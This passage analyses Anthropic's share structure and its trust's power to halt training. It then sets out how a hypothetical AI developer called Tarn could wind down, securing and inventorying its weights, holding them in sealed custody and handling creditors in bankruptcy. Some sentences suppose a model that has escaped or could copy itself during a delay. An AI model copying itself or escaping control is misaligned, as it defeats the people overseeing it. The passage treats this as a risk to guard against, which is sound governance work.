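| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |

The trust and the founders vote in separate elections. The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The founders' Class F share lets them choose the other three and decide almost every other stockholder vote, and Anthropic cannot dilute that power by issuing more stock.

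The founders own much less of the company than their votes suggest. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each has about 240 million Class A shares. A fund that Anthropic set up for public benefit holds 846.8 million shares of Class N stock, or roughly 5% of the total. These figures give a rough estimate of the founders' combined stake:

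total shares ≈ 846.8 million ÷ 0.05 ≈ 16.9 billion

founders' stake ≈ (7 × 240 million) ÷ 16.9 billion ≈ 10%

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do so, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general votes.

Founder control ends after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds the Class F share, so at least five must leave. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the Class A stockholders. A split among the founders is therefore one of the few situations in which public investors could decide a vote.

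KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. This slows a hostile takeover, but it could also slow the trust, because Delaware normally lets stockholders remove directors from such a board only for cause, such as misconduct. The trust could act quickly after the founders leave only if the certificate of incorporation preserved its power to remove directors for any reason.

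### The employee vote

A month before the filing, Anthropic was planning to give employees stock that would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). This became Class E stock. It qualifies the trust's main power in the following way:

1. The trustees appoint or remove a director.
2. In certain cases, the board's nominating committee can refer their decision to the employees.
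3. The employees vote on it with their Class E stock.

The S-1 states that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove its directors. This procedure is presumably one reason for the word "generally". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

The founders also have a say in whether the employees vote at all, because Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's decisions. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but exempts a company when one holder controls the election of its board. The trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, which allows a founder to sit on the committee.

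Employees might well support the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff sided with the chief executive against the board, and employees with savings in Anthropic stock have a reason to dislike a long halt. But many Anthropic employees reportedly think the company's strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. If the trustees explained that they were removing a director for ignoring that danger, the staff might back them.

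### Who can change the trust

The trust's share has no expiry date, but Anthropic can still change the arrangement. Stokel-Walker reports that this requires substantial agreement from several parties. The S-1 also provides for the Class T share ceasing to exist or passing to someone who is not bound by Anthropic's mission. KSL explains that the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions in that case. However, nobody independent would then choose most of the directors.

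One way to weaken the trust is to amend the certificate of incorporation, but the trust's class vote makes this difficult without the trustees' agreement. The other way is to change the trust agreement, which governs the trustees. If that agreement lets stockholders replace the trustees or end the trust, the certificate offers much weaker protection.

Readers of the older documents had trouble working out which route the 2023 override used. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier certificate, found that the Class T stock would last until the trust agreed to convert it, and that Anthropic could not remove the stock's powers before then. This seemed so inconsistent with another article of the certificate that the author suspected a misreading. loops found that the certificate as amended in September 2026 also required the trust's consent to a conversion, along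 with supermajorities of several classes of stock, and reasoned that the override must therefore be in the trust agreement.

The founders' share would greatly affect any override that counted general votes. **Illustration, with invented thresholds:** suppose a change to the trust needs 75% of those votes. The founders start with 50.1%, so they need another 24.9 points from holders who have 49.9 between them:

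24.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 50%

At a threshold of 85%, the founders need about 70% of the remaining votes, and their own Class A shares supply some of those. Everyone else has at most 49.9% of the vote, which is too little to meet any supermajority threshold. The supermajority rule was written to let investors correct a failed experiment, but it would now let the founders block that correction.

### If the trustees want to stop a training run

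Suppose the trustees conclude that Anthropic should stop a training run, and Dario Amodei refuses. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Step | Likely time | What could block or delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees learn enough to judge the run | Days to months | Anthropic has the evidence and may not have to tell them about the run |
| They ask management and the board to stop it | Days | Neither has to agree |
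| The trust's four directors vote for a halt | Days | One refusal or one empty seat |
| The trustees replace any directors who refuse | A day to several months | Disagreement among the trustees, a lack of candidates or an employee vote |
| The new majority votes for a halt | Days | The new directors may decide that the run is safe |
| Management stops the run | Hours to weeks | A lawsuit, resignations or a staff revolt |

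The run could stop within a week if everyone the trustees have chosen agrees with them. If the trustees have to replace directors and win an employee vote, stopping it could take months, and the run might finish first.

The first step, learning of an event in time to intervene, may be the hardest. Before the offering, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain events, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. For a transfer of stock with at least half the voting power, an earlier certificate gave the trust five calendar days to intervene. California gets 21 days' notice of a similar change at OpenAI. Five days would be enough for a well-prepared trust whose directors already agreed with it. But loops does not list the start of an ordinary training run among these events, so the trustees might depend on management or their directors to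 tell them about it.

At the third step, the trust has no votes to spare. If the other three directors oppose a halt, all four of the trust's directors must support it. Suppose each has an 80% chance of agreeing with the trustees, and they decide independently. The chance that all four agree is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

Real directors influence one another, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a majority of one is a weak way to carry out someone else's decision.

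An empty trust seat makes the position worse, because the trust can lose its majority among the directors in office. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. For about five months, the trust had three of the six directors. Under the September certificate, the chief executive could break a tie, so if Amodei had opposed a halt and the board had split three to three, the run would have continued. If that rule survives in the current certificate, the trustees should always have a replacement ready.

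If the founders dispute the removal of a director, the Court of Chancery can decide in an expedited case who belongs on the board. Until it decides, the court often bars the company from acting outside its ordinary business. Training models is Anthropic's ordinary business, so that order wouldn't stop a training run, and the trust would have to ask for a separate one that did. The judge might refuse, since no document gives the trustees a right to have the run stopped.

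### Choosing directors is different from ordering a halt

The S-1 states that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. The trustees can advise the company and choose most of the directors who supervise its managers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article from the week before the filing, says the trust can block important decisions. This is accurate if it refers to changes in the trust's own powers or to what friendly directors might do, but it would be misleading if applied to decisions about a training run or a release.

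Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the trust's approval for some risk assessments, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy. The directors' role is also less certain than it seems. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Under Delaware law the board could still insist on deference, since managers work under its authority, but it would first have to learn of the decision and choose to take it over.

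OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without replacing anyone, which gives it an advantage over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust potentially has wider reach, because a board that shared its view could stop training and internal use as well as a release, for as long as it liked. The committee's power is more useful in a sudden danger, but the trust's may be better for dealing with a chief executive who has become reckless over several years, provided that employees do not overrule it.

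### Who can enforce the trust agreement

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

Neither Anthropic's managers nor its stockholders are well placed to protect safety by suing the trustees. The managers are unlikely to sue them for being too lenient with Anthropic. A stockholder group would need a great deal of money even if the required stake were small. At the offer price of $83 a share, 1% of the company was worth about $14 billion. Investors of that size are more likely to sue trustees for stopping a profitable model than for letting a dangerous one continue, and would argue that the trustees had given too little weight to stockholders' interests. The enforcement rules may therefore make the trustees more cautious about using their power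 than about failing to use it.

An attorney general might try to enforce the trust as a charity, since its purpose is to benefit humanity. But the trustees must also weigh stockholders' financial interests, so a judge may find it hard to call the trust charitable. The fund that received 5% of the company doesn't solve this problem. Even if its shares eventually reach charities that an attorney general supervises, they are Class N shares, which have no vote on Anthropic's general business.

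Outsiders could not check most of this before the offering. In October, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement. The trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in certain ways. On 22 October, four days before the filing, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The S-1 made the share structure much clearer, but a prospectus does not show what the trustees ask the company or how they would respond to a dangerous model. Kolter's testimony gave the public a little evidence of how OpenAI's committee had behaved, but there is no comparable account of the trust.

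### The case for the design

The structure protects Anthropic's directors from investors who want faster growth. Public stockholders cannot replace the board after a bad quarter, and a hostile buyer cannot take control by buying Class A shares. KSL connects this protection with the company's fear that authoritarians could gain control of powerful AI. If the directors delayed a model for six months, the share price might fall, but investors could not remove them.

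Founder control may also help. The filing describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report. This is the company's own assessment, but the Class F share does let the founders give away most of their wealth without handing the company to people who care less about safety. It also prevents any single founder from controlling the vote.

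Investors are used to founder control. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust is more unusual, and Anthropic introduced it gradually. The trust began with one board seat, gained a majority while the company was still private, and kept that majority through the largest public offering on record. Investors could have refused to buy unless Anthropic removed the trust, much as investors pressed OpenAI to restructure, but they bought shares that came with almost no influence.

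*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary written before the prospectus appeared, considers whether Anthropic's scaling policy, customers, computing suppliers, public stockholders or the trust could delay the company's next training run, and dismisses all but the trust. It fairly explains why the trust matters, since the other four either depend on Anthropic's own promises or have financial reasons to want the run to continue.

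### The critics' case

Critics object first to the power of the founders, who manage the company, choose three of its directors and may be able to overrule the trust with the employees' help. The founders were also involved in selecting the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees now elect their successors, so the founders' influence should weaken over time unless each generation of trustees picks people like itself.

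The trustees' expertise is a separate problem, because none of them made their name in AI safety. One of the five seats was empty in late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a think tank on national security, and Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October, belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on national security (Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Paul Christiano, who did make his name in AI safety, was among the first trustees but left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

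Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. This criticism is strongest when the trustees must decide whether a particular model is dangerous, because they would rely heavily on Anthropic's explanation. It is weaker when they choose directors, because Bernanke and Fontaine have useful experience for that task. The trustees could rely less on Anthropic by filling the empty seat with a safety researcher and paying outside experts to examine the evidence.

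Mowshowitz also concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone, beyond admitting outside evaluators, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. The company did delay pretraining by at least six weeks in November, so it will accept some sacrifice. But a director who opposed a longer halt could cite the filing as evidence that stopping would threaten the business, and the trust's directors would have to be willing to vote for a halt anyway.

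### What stockholders and the public can compel

| | Trust's power over directors | Founders' general vote | Employee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The trustees, through the Class T share | The co-founders, through the Class F share | Employees, through Class E stock |
| What triggers it? | The trustees' own judgment | A stockholder vote | For the trust's choices, a referral by the nominating committee |
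| What does it order? | The election or removal of a majority of the directors | The election of the other directors, and decisions on general matters | A decision on the trust's choice |
| Who enforces it? | The trustees, in court if necessary | The founders' company, in court if necessary | A court, under the certificate |
| Who can override or amend it? | Several parties together, and perhaps the founders with the employees | Probably nobody without the founders, while at least three remain | Probably the board and founders, with the employees if the change harms Class E |

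Public stockholders do not appear in the table because they cannot compel anything through their votes. Lichtenberg quotes the S-1 as warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They can ask for some company records. Those with $2 million in shares can also sue over how the board balances profit and public benefit, but a win would probably only force the directors to reconsider.

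Stockholders can leave easily, but their departure takes no money out of Anthropic because other investors pay for their shares. The company keeps the roughly $117 billion it expected to retain from the offering and a simultaneous private sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Business partners once had a little more financial influence. Before the offering, Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions. It then bought about $10 billion of stock, which halved the amount it could still withhold. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance it, bought about $1 billion of stock, so it has another reason to want the company to grow.

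Winding down Anthropic would be legally simpler than winding down OpenAI, but only for insiders. The trust's four directors could adopt a resolution to dissolve the company, and the founders' 50.1% would normally be enough to approve it without any public stockholder's support, unless the certificate requires another vote. Neither the trust nor the founders could do this alone, and no outsider could force them to do it.

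The public has less power over Anthropic than over OpenAI, because Anthropic has no charitable parent and no agreement with California like OpenAI's. People outside the company must rely on a regulator or on a lawsuit under general law, such as the one that four nonprofits brought against Anthropic and its rivals in November. Letting the trust halt a model directly, as the Tarn Council can, would improve the arrangement. The board and founders have the votes to amend the certificate to allow this, but nobody outside the company can require them to.

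## Carrying out a wind-down of an AI developer

If the trust's directors and the founders agreed to close Anthropic, they would have to deal with almost $900 billion of promised payments and models that any rival would like to buy. Tarn would face the same problems on a smaller scale if the Council reached the last of its four stages and required a wind-down that barred any sale of the weights.

### The order of work

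Once a company announces that it is closing, its staff start looking for jobs, its creditors start calling, and anyone with access to the weights has a new reason to copy them. Tarn should therefore finish the first two of these steps before it tells the public:

1. Stop training. Tarn ends every training run, stops using its models to design new ones, and preserves its logs for the Evaluator and later claimants.
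2. Secure the weights and list every copy, including backups, partly trained versions, versions adapted for customers, and copies on cloud companies' computers. The Evaluator checks the list against storage and network records, because Tarn's own list would omit any copy that someone wanted to hide.
3. Keep essential services running for a set period, perhaps six months, on older models that the Evaluator considers safe. Tarn accepts no new customers. If it has no safe model to fall back on, the services have to stop at once.
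4. Give notice to customers, creditors, regulators and employees. Federal law generally requires an employer with at least 100 workers to give them 60 days' warning of a closure.
5. Settle claims.
6. Deal with the staff. The security engineers and the people who run the remaining services get a large bonus for staying to the end. The others get severance pay and a reminder that they may not take trade secrets with them.
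7. Dispose of what remains, including the weights, training data, code, computers and any money left for stockholders.

Drafters should not assume that employees will cooperate with a wind-down, given the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023, so the money for their bonuses needs to be set aside beforehand.

The Council can order Tarn to stop operating, but formal dissolution still needs a stockholder vote. Tarn's founders can address this by signing an agreement to vote for dissolution if the Council requires a wind-down, and by making early investors sign it too. People who buy shares on an exchange will not sign this agreement, which is another reason to settle the matter while the company is private.

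### Delaware's rules for a dissolved company

Under the Delaware Code's *Continuation of corporation after dissolution* (2012), a Delaware corporation continues to exist for three years after it dissolves, or longer if the Court of Chancery extends the period. It can use that time to handle lawsuits, sell property and pay what it owes, but not to carry on its old business. Tarn should therefore complete its six months of services before it files for dissolution.

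The company can settle with its creditors under the court's supervision. It notifies known claimants, publishes the notice for unknown ones, and sets a deadline for claims at least 60 days away. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *CHAPTER 266*, the notice must disclose the company's payments to stockholders in each of the three years before it dissolved, so creditors can see whether the owners took money out first. The court also decides how much the company must set aside for future claims. These are claims likely to arise within five years, or up to ten if the court chooses, according to MorrisAnderson's *DELAWARE’S LONG-FORM DISSOLUTION STATUTE*.

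A board can write its own plan for paying claims without going to court. This is quicker, but a creditor can later argue that the directors set aside too little.

On either route, the company must pay creditors before stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Payment and distribution to claimants and stockholders* (2025) requires a company on the supervised route to pay accepted claims and post the security the court ordered. If there isn't enough money, it pays creditors with higher priority first, and those of equal rank share in proportion to their claims. Under *Del. Code tit. 8 § 282*, stockholders who received money may have to return up to the amount they received.

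An AI developer would find it very difficult to reserve money for future harm. A stolen copy of Tarn's model might shut down a hospital eight years after Tarn closed. In *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court considered asbestos claims brought more than ten years after a company dissolved, when its only remaining asset was unused insurance. According to the National Law Review, the court held that the five-to-ten-year rule protects directors and stockholders and is not a deadline for suing the company. But victims cannot recover money from a company with no assets, so a long-lasting insurance policy would help Tarn's future victims more than the right to sue alone.

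### Keeping a charity's assets in charitable use

When a charity closes, it must pay its debts and give what remains to another charity with a similar purpose. Bankruptcy does not remove this duty. Creditors cannot force a nonprofit into bankruptcy, and one that files voluntarily must still follow state charity law when it sells property.

At OpenAI, the charitable asset is the Foundation's stake in the company, while the company owns the weights. If the company closed and sold its weights to a rival for a fair price, the Foundation's share of the proceeds would have to stay in charitable use, but the model would not. Charity law protects the value of the assets, which even a sale to a reckless buyer may preserve.

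Deleting the weights would destroy an asset that could have funded a great deal of charity, so the Foundation's directors would have to show that deletion served its mission. The founding documents should therefore expressly allow deletion as well as closure.

### Four choices for the weights

| | Sale | Transfer to a safer steward | Sealed custody | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the model? | The buyer uses and develops it | An approved body runs it within set limits | Nobody runs it unless several custodians agree | Nobody can run it, if no copy survives |
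| What do creditors get? | The most | Whatever the steward can afford | Nothing, and somebody must pay for storage | Nothing |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Hardly ever | Yes, if the terms allow it | Yes | No |
| What is the main danger? | A careless or hostile buyer | The steward runs short of money or changes its mind | Theft, or pressure to reopen it | A hidden copy, or the loss of evidence |
| When does it fit? | The model is safe and the managers were the problem | People depend on a model that is safe under limits | Courts or researchers still need the model | The model is dangerous and nobody needs it |

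Sealed custody works best if no single custodian can open the file. Tarn could encrypt the weights and split the key among five institutions so that any three can rebuild it. Suppose each institution has a 5% chance of losing control of its part to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least three parts is:

(10 × 0.05³ × 0.95²) + (5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

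With a single custodian, it would be 5%. The same arithmetic applies to accidental loss, since the file becomes unreadable only if three institutions lose their parts. Destroying all five parts later makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. None of this helps if an unencrypted copy survives, so the inventory in step 2 matters more than the encryption.

If a model has already escaped once, Tarn should first place its weights in custody, then delete them on a fixed date, perhaps after two years, unless the Evaluator and the Council agree in writing to keep them longer. Deleting them immediately would better protect against theft but would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Older models that customers rely on can go to a steward.

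### When regulators have ordered deletion

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has required several companies to delete models. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. According to the FTC, the company misled many of them about this and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had built with its users' pictures.

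In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled an FTC case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed with the data. The next year the FTC reached similar settlements with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, over customers' videos, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its shops. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete what they had made from its images. It was bankrupt at the time, so the bankruptcy court had to approve its settlement.

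These orders show that a regulator can require a company to give up a model, but they do little to solve the problem at a frontier developer. The FTC acted because the companies had obtained or used data improperly, and that reasoning doesn't cover a dangerous model built from lawful data. The companies also agreed to the orders, and facial recognition was at most a small part of WW's or Rite Aid's business. A developer whose whole value lies in its models would fight such an order for years.

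Widely copied models are the hardest to wind down. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order against the developer does not apply to the thousands of people who have downloaded them. Even if the weights stay secret, a rival may have trained its own model on the original's outputs. Deleting a model also leaves the data, the code and the staff's knowledge, which a well-funded buyer could use to build a similar one. An order meant to end a capability would have to cover these too, and would probably still only delay its return.

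### What bankruptcy changes

A developer that cannot pay its debts will probably end up in federal bankruptcy court, where it can try to reorganise under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code or liquidate under Chapter 7. Filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits and debt collection so that no creditor can seize assets ahead of the others. The stay could also halt the Council's suit to enforce an order against Tarn.

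The bankruptcy stay does not stop governments from using their "police and regulatory power" or enforcing judgments that are not for money, under the text quoted in Buchanan's *Police and Regulatory Powers, Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code*. According to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code, Congress meant this exception to be narrow. It covers actions to protect public health and safety, but not a government's attempt to protect its own financial interest in the company's property. In a 2025 case about Black Diamond Energy, a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the stay did not block enforcement actions driven by safety, according to Kotler and Heaton's *Stay Doesn’t Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions* (2026). An attorney general's suit to keep a dangerous model switched off would probably qualify for the exception.

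A private group could not continue its suit without the bankruptcy judge's permission, even if it acted for the public. The Justice Department's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* cites a 1983 case in which an environmental group sued a bankrupt company under the Clean Water Act, and the court refused to treat the group as a governmental unit. The Council would therefore need the judge's permission, and it should know in advance which state official could act without it.

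Even a government cannot be certain that the exception to the bankruptcy stay will let its claims proceed. During the drug company Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy, its lawyers obtained a separate injunction that temporarily barred some claims the stay might not have covered, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*.

Bankruptcy also weakens the Council's rights under its documents. Tarn could reject its contract with the Council, which would leave the Council with a claim for money. A Chapter 11 plan can cancel existing shares and give the company a new certificate of incorporation, which Delaware law lets the company adopt without the usual votes. The Council might try to veto the bankruptcy filing, but courts have split on such vetoes. In 2016 a Delaware bankruptcy court refused to enforce one that a lender had obtained through a single special share. In 2018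 a federal appeals court upheld one that belonged to a genuine investor. The Council is neither a lender nor an investor, so its position is uncertain.

The order of payment in bankruptcy is roughly this:

1. lenders with collateral, from the proceeds of that collateral;
2. the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers and people who work for the company after it files;
3. recent wages, up to a limit of about $17,000 per employee, and certain taxes;
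4. ordinary creditors, including suppliers with claims for broken contracts;
5. stockholders.

Tarn should never pledge its weights as collateral, because a lender could then insist on their sale.

The people who run a bankrupt company also have to raise money for its creditors, often with little time. In November 2026, LIV Golf, a professional golf league, abandoned its plan to reorganise after a lender withdrew a promised $300 million, according to Law360's *Bankrupt LIV Golf Scraps 'LIV 2.0' Plan, Moves To Wind Down*. A developer that entered bankruptcy with a careful plan for its models could also lose control of that plan if a lender withdrew its funding.

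Safety can still influence a sale. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen states objected to selling customers' DNA data without their consent. The buyer was a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, which promised to honour the existing privacy policies. It also bid $305 million, more than the $256 million a drug company had offered, so the judge did not have to choose between the safer buyer and the higher price. The law does limit creditors' interests in hazardous property. In Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey (1986), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon toxic waste in violation of laws that protect public health, but no comparable law yet covers model weights.

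### Purdue's new purpose

Purdue's bankruptcy changed the owner and purpose of a dangerous business without closing it. The company made OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and filed for Chapter 11 in September 2019 while facing lawsuits across the United States over its part in the opioid crisis. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a plan that would have protected its owners, the Sackler family, from claims that people had not agreed to give up. A judge approved a revised plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, almost seven years after the filing.

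Purdue no longer exists as an operating company. Its business now belongs to Knoa Pharma, a company wholly owned by a new nonprofit, the Knoa Foundation. The company and the foundation have separate boards, and none of the members had previously worked with Purdue, according to Knoa Pharma (2026). The company does not have to maximise profits. It still makes opioids but may not promote them, and an independent monitor checks that it obeys a court order on how it operates. The settlement is worth $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers, and requires the release of more than 30 million documents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026). The arrangement is still very new, and Knoa only replaced its interim chief executive with a permanent one, Michael Goettler, in July.

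Some critics wanted Purdue broken up instead, according to BINJ's *Just Say Knoa* (2026). But patients still need its medicines, and an AI developer's customers might likewise say they still need its models. A steward modelled on Knoa could sell Tarn's older models, train no new ones, and answer to a monitor with access to its computers.

The Purdue arrangement would be hard to repeat with an AI developer. Governments and victims were among Purdue's main creditors, and they wanted its value to go towards repairing the harm. An AI developer's largest creditors would probably be its computing suppliers, who want to be paid. A delay like Purdue's seven years of litigation would also matter much more, because during that time an AI model could copy itself or people could use it to design more capable models.

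### Anthropic's $895 billion

By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to pay $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, with some payments running to 2045. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, or about 24%, is subject to termination rights or unmet conditions. A later filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

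On the other side, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, as Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports. The share sales in November added about $117 billion:

$131.9 billion + $117 billion ≈ $249 billion

This leaves out what the company has earned and spent since September, as well as $14.8 billion of unused credit, which lenders would be unlikely to provide to a company that was closing.

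Most of the $895 billion is for services that suppliers have not yet delivered, so Anthropic does not owe that money today. If the company closed, the suppliers would claim damages. Their losses would depend on how much Anthropic could cancel and how much of the capacity they could rent to someone else. The next table counts both amounts as "cancelled".

| Share cancelled | Claims left | Cash left over or missing | Paid on each dollar of claims |
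|---|---|---|---|
| None | $895 billion | $646 billion missing | 28 cents |
| 24% | $682 billion | $433 billion missing | 37 cents |
| 50% | $448 billion | $199 billion missing | 56 cents |
| 75% | $224 billion | $25 billion left over | In full |
| 90% | $90 billion | $159 billion left over | In full |

The cash covers the claims once the cancelled share reaches:

1 − (249 ÷ 895) ≈ 72%

Anthropic could plausibly afford a wind-down, because its computing suppliers should be able to find other customers. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic told investors demand for advanced AI was likely to exceed the available supply of computing. But the other customers would mostly be AI developers. The wind-down is therefore affordable to the extent that rivals take over Anthropic's computers, which a safety-minded holder of wind-down rights would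 want to avoid.

Google and Amazon would also dispute the word "cancelled". If Anthropic spends less with them than the agreed minimum, it must pay the difference, and they could argue they are owed it even if they rent the machines to someone else. Microsoft's contract is a little more flexible, because Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, which is more than Anthropic has in cash.

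| Claimant | What could it claim? | When is it paid? | How might it resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Wages and severance | Early, up to the limit | By leaving, or by backing a buyer |
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | At least $276.2 billion in minimum payments | With ordinary creditors, unless they hold collateral | By demanding the full minimum and the sale of anything valuable |
| Broadcom | About $161 billion of equipment leases, by a September draft of the filing, and any loans | From the equipment first, then with ordinary creditors | By seeking a buyer who will take over the leases |
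| xAI | Little after 90 days' notice, on a deal worth up to $84.5 billion | With ordinary creditors | It has little reason to, since it can use the computers itself |
| Stockholders | Whatever is left | Last | By suing the directors and pressing for a sale |

Some suppliers also own shares in the developer and would lose more as owners than as creditors if it closed. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% after the offering. At the offer price, that stake was worth about $200 billion, nearly twice the payments guaranteed to Amazon. Amazon would therefore have reason to oppose a closure even if it were paid in full as a creditor, and it could afford a very long lawsuit.

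Broadcom has an unusual amount at risk. It offers Anthropic up to $42 billion in loans for chip rent, with 9% interest added to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Each $10 billion borrowed would grow to about $13 billion over three years. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, other lenders have provided roughly $35 billion for Anthropic's chip systems, and Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying.

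Running the existing services for longer would help a little. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion and its computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion. Two more quarters like that would leave about $14 billion before salaries and other costs, though customers would start leaving as soon as they heard about the wind-down.

The obvious way to fill a gap of $433 billion is to sell the weights. At the offer price, the whole company was worth about $1.4 trillion, and much of that value depends on its models. Every new commitment therefore makes it harder to delete the weights, because it adds a creditor who would lose money if that happened. Tarn should negotiate a clause in each supply contract that caps its payments at six months' worth if the Council orders a wind-down. Suppliers will charge for this clause, but they will charge much less if Tarn negotiates it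 before it depends on them.

### Preparing and paying in advance

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large American banks to file resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how they could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. A plan identifies the services that must continue, the contracts and staff they depend on, and the money available to keep them going. If regulators find a plan inadequate, they can restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks. Wells Fargo failed to correct all the faults in time, so the regulators barred it for several months from buying non-bank companies or setting up new international banking units.

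The threat of restrictions gives managers a reason to take the plan seriously. Tarn's certificate could create a similar threat by forbidding larger training runs until the Evaluator has approved the wind-down plan. But a plan can be too optimistic. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first plan in December 2022 and failed three months later, and the government could not find a buyer over the first weekend.

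Nuclear power offers a better example of how to fund a wind-down. Before an American reactor starts up, its operator must show how it will pay to dismantle the reactor. Most operators build up a trust fund that they cannot spend on anything else, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks its size at least every two years. After an operator certifies that it has shut the reactor permanently and removed the fuel, its licence no longer allows it to run the reactor. But the United States has no permanent place to put the fuel, so it stays in guarded storage, often at the old site and for far longer than planned. Sealed custody of an AI model could drag on in the same way if nobody sets an end date.

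**Illustration, with invented figures:** Tarn estimates what an orderly wind-down would cost if its customers stopped paying.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six months of essential services, at $40 million a month | $240 million |
| Bonuses for 100 essential employees, at $500,000 each | $50 million |
| Custody of the weights for up to ten years, at $5 million a year | $50 million |
| Lawyers, the Evaluator and the handling of claims | $60 million |
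| Total | $400 million |

Tarn could pay this into a trust in five yearly instalments of $80 million, which a company worth $20 billion can afford. The $20 million in the Council's escrow account would cover only the Council's experts and lawyers. An independent trustee should hold the wind-down fund for the stated purposes alone, so that creditors cannot easily claim it if Tarn goes bankrupt. The trustee should also review the estimate every year, since a fund that was large enough for Tarn's first model may be far too small for its fifth.

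### A wind-down checklist

The Council can test most of these points while Tarn is still healthy. A yearly rehearsal would test the most important one by giving Tarn one day to find every copy of a model the Evaluator chooses.

| What to prepare | Ready when | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to close | The founders and early investors have agreed to vote for dissolution | Tarn lists its shares before they sign |
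| Stopping training | Two people outside management can cut off the training computers | Runs continue on a partner's machines |
| Inventory of weights | The Evaluator's count of copies matches Tarn's | Nobody can explain a large transfer of data |
| Essential services | Customers know which older model they would use, and for how long | The end date moves more than once |
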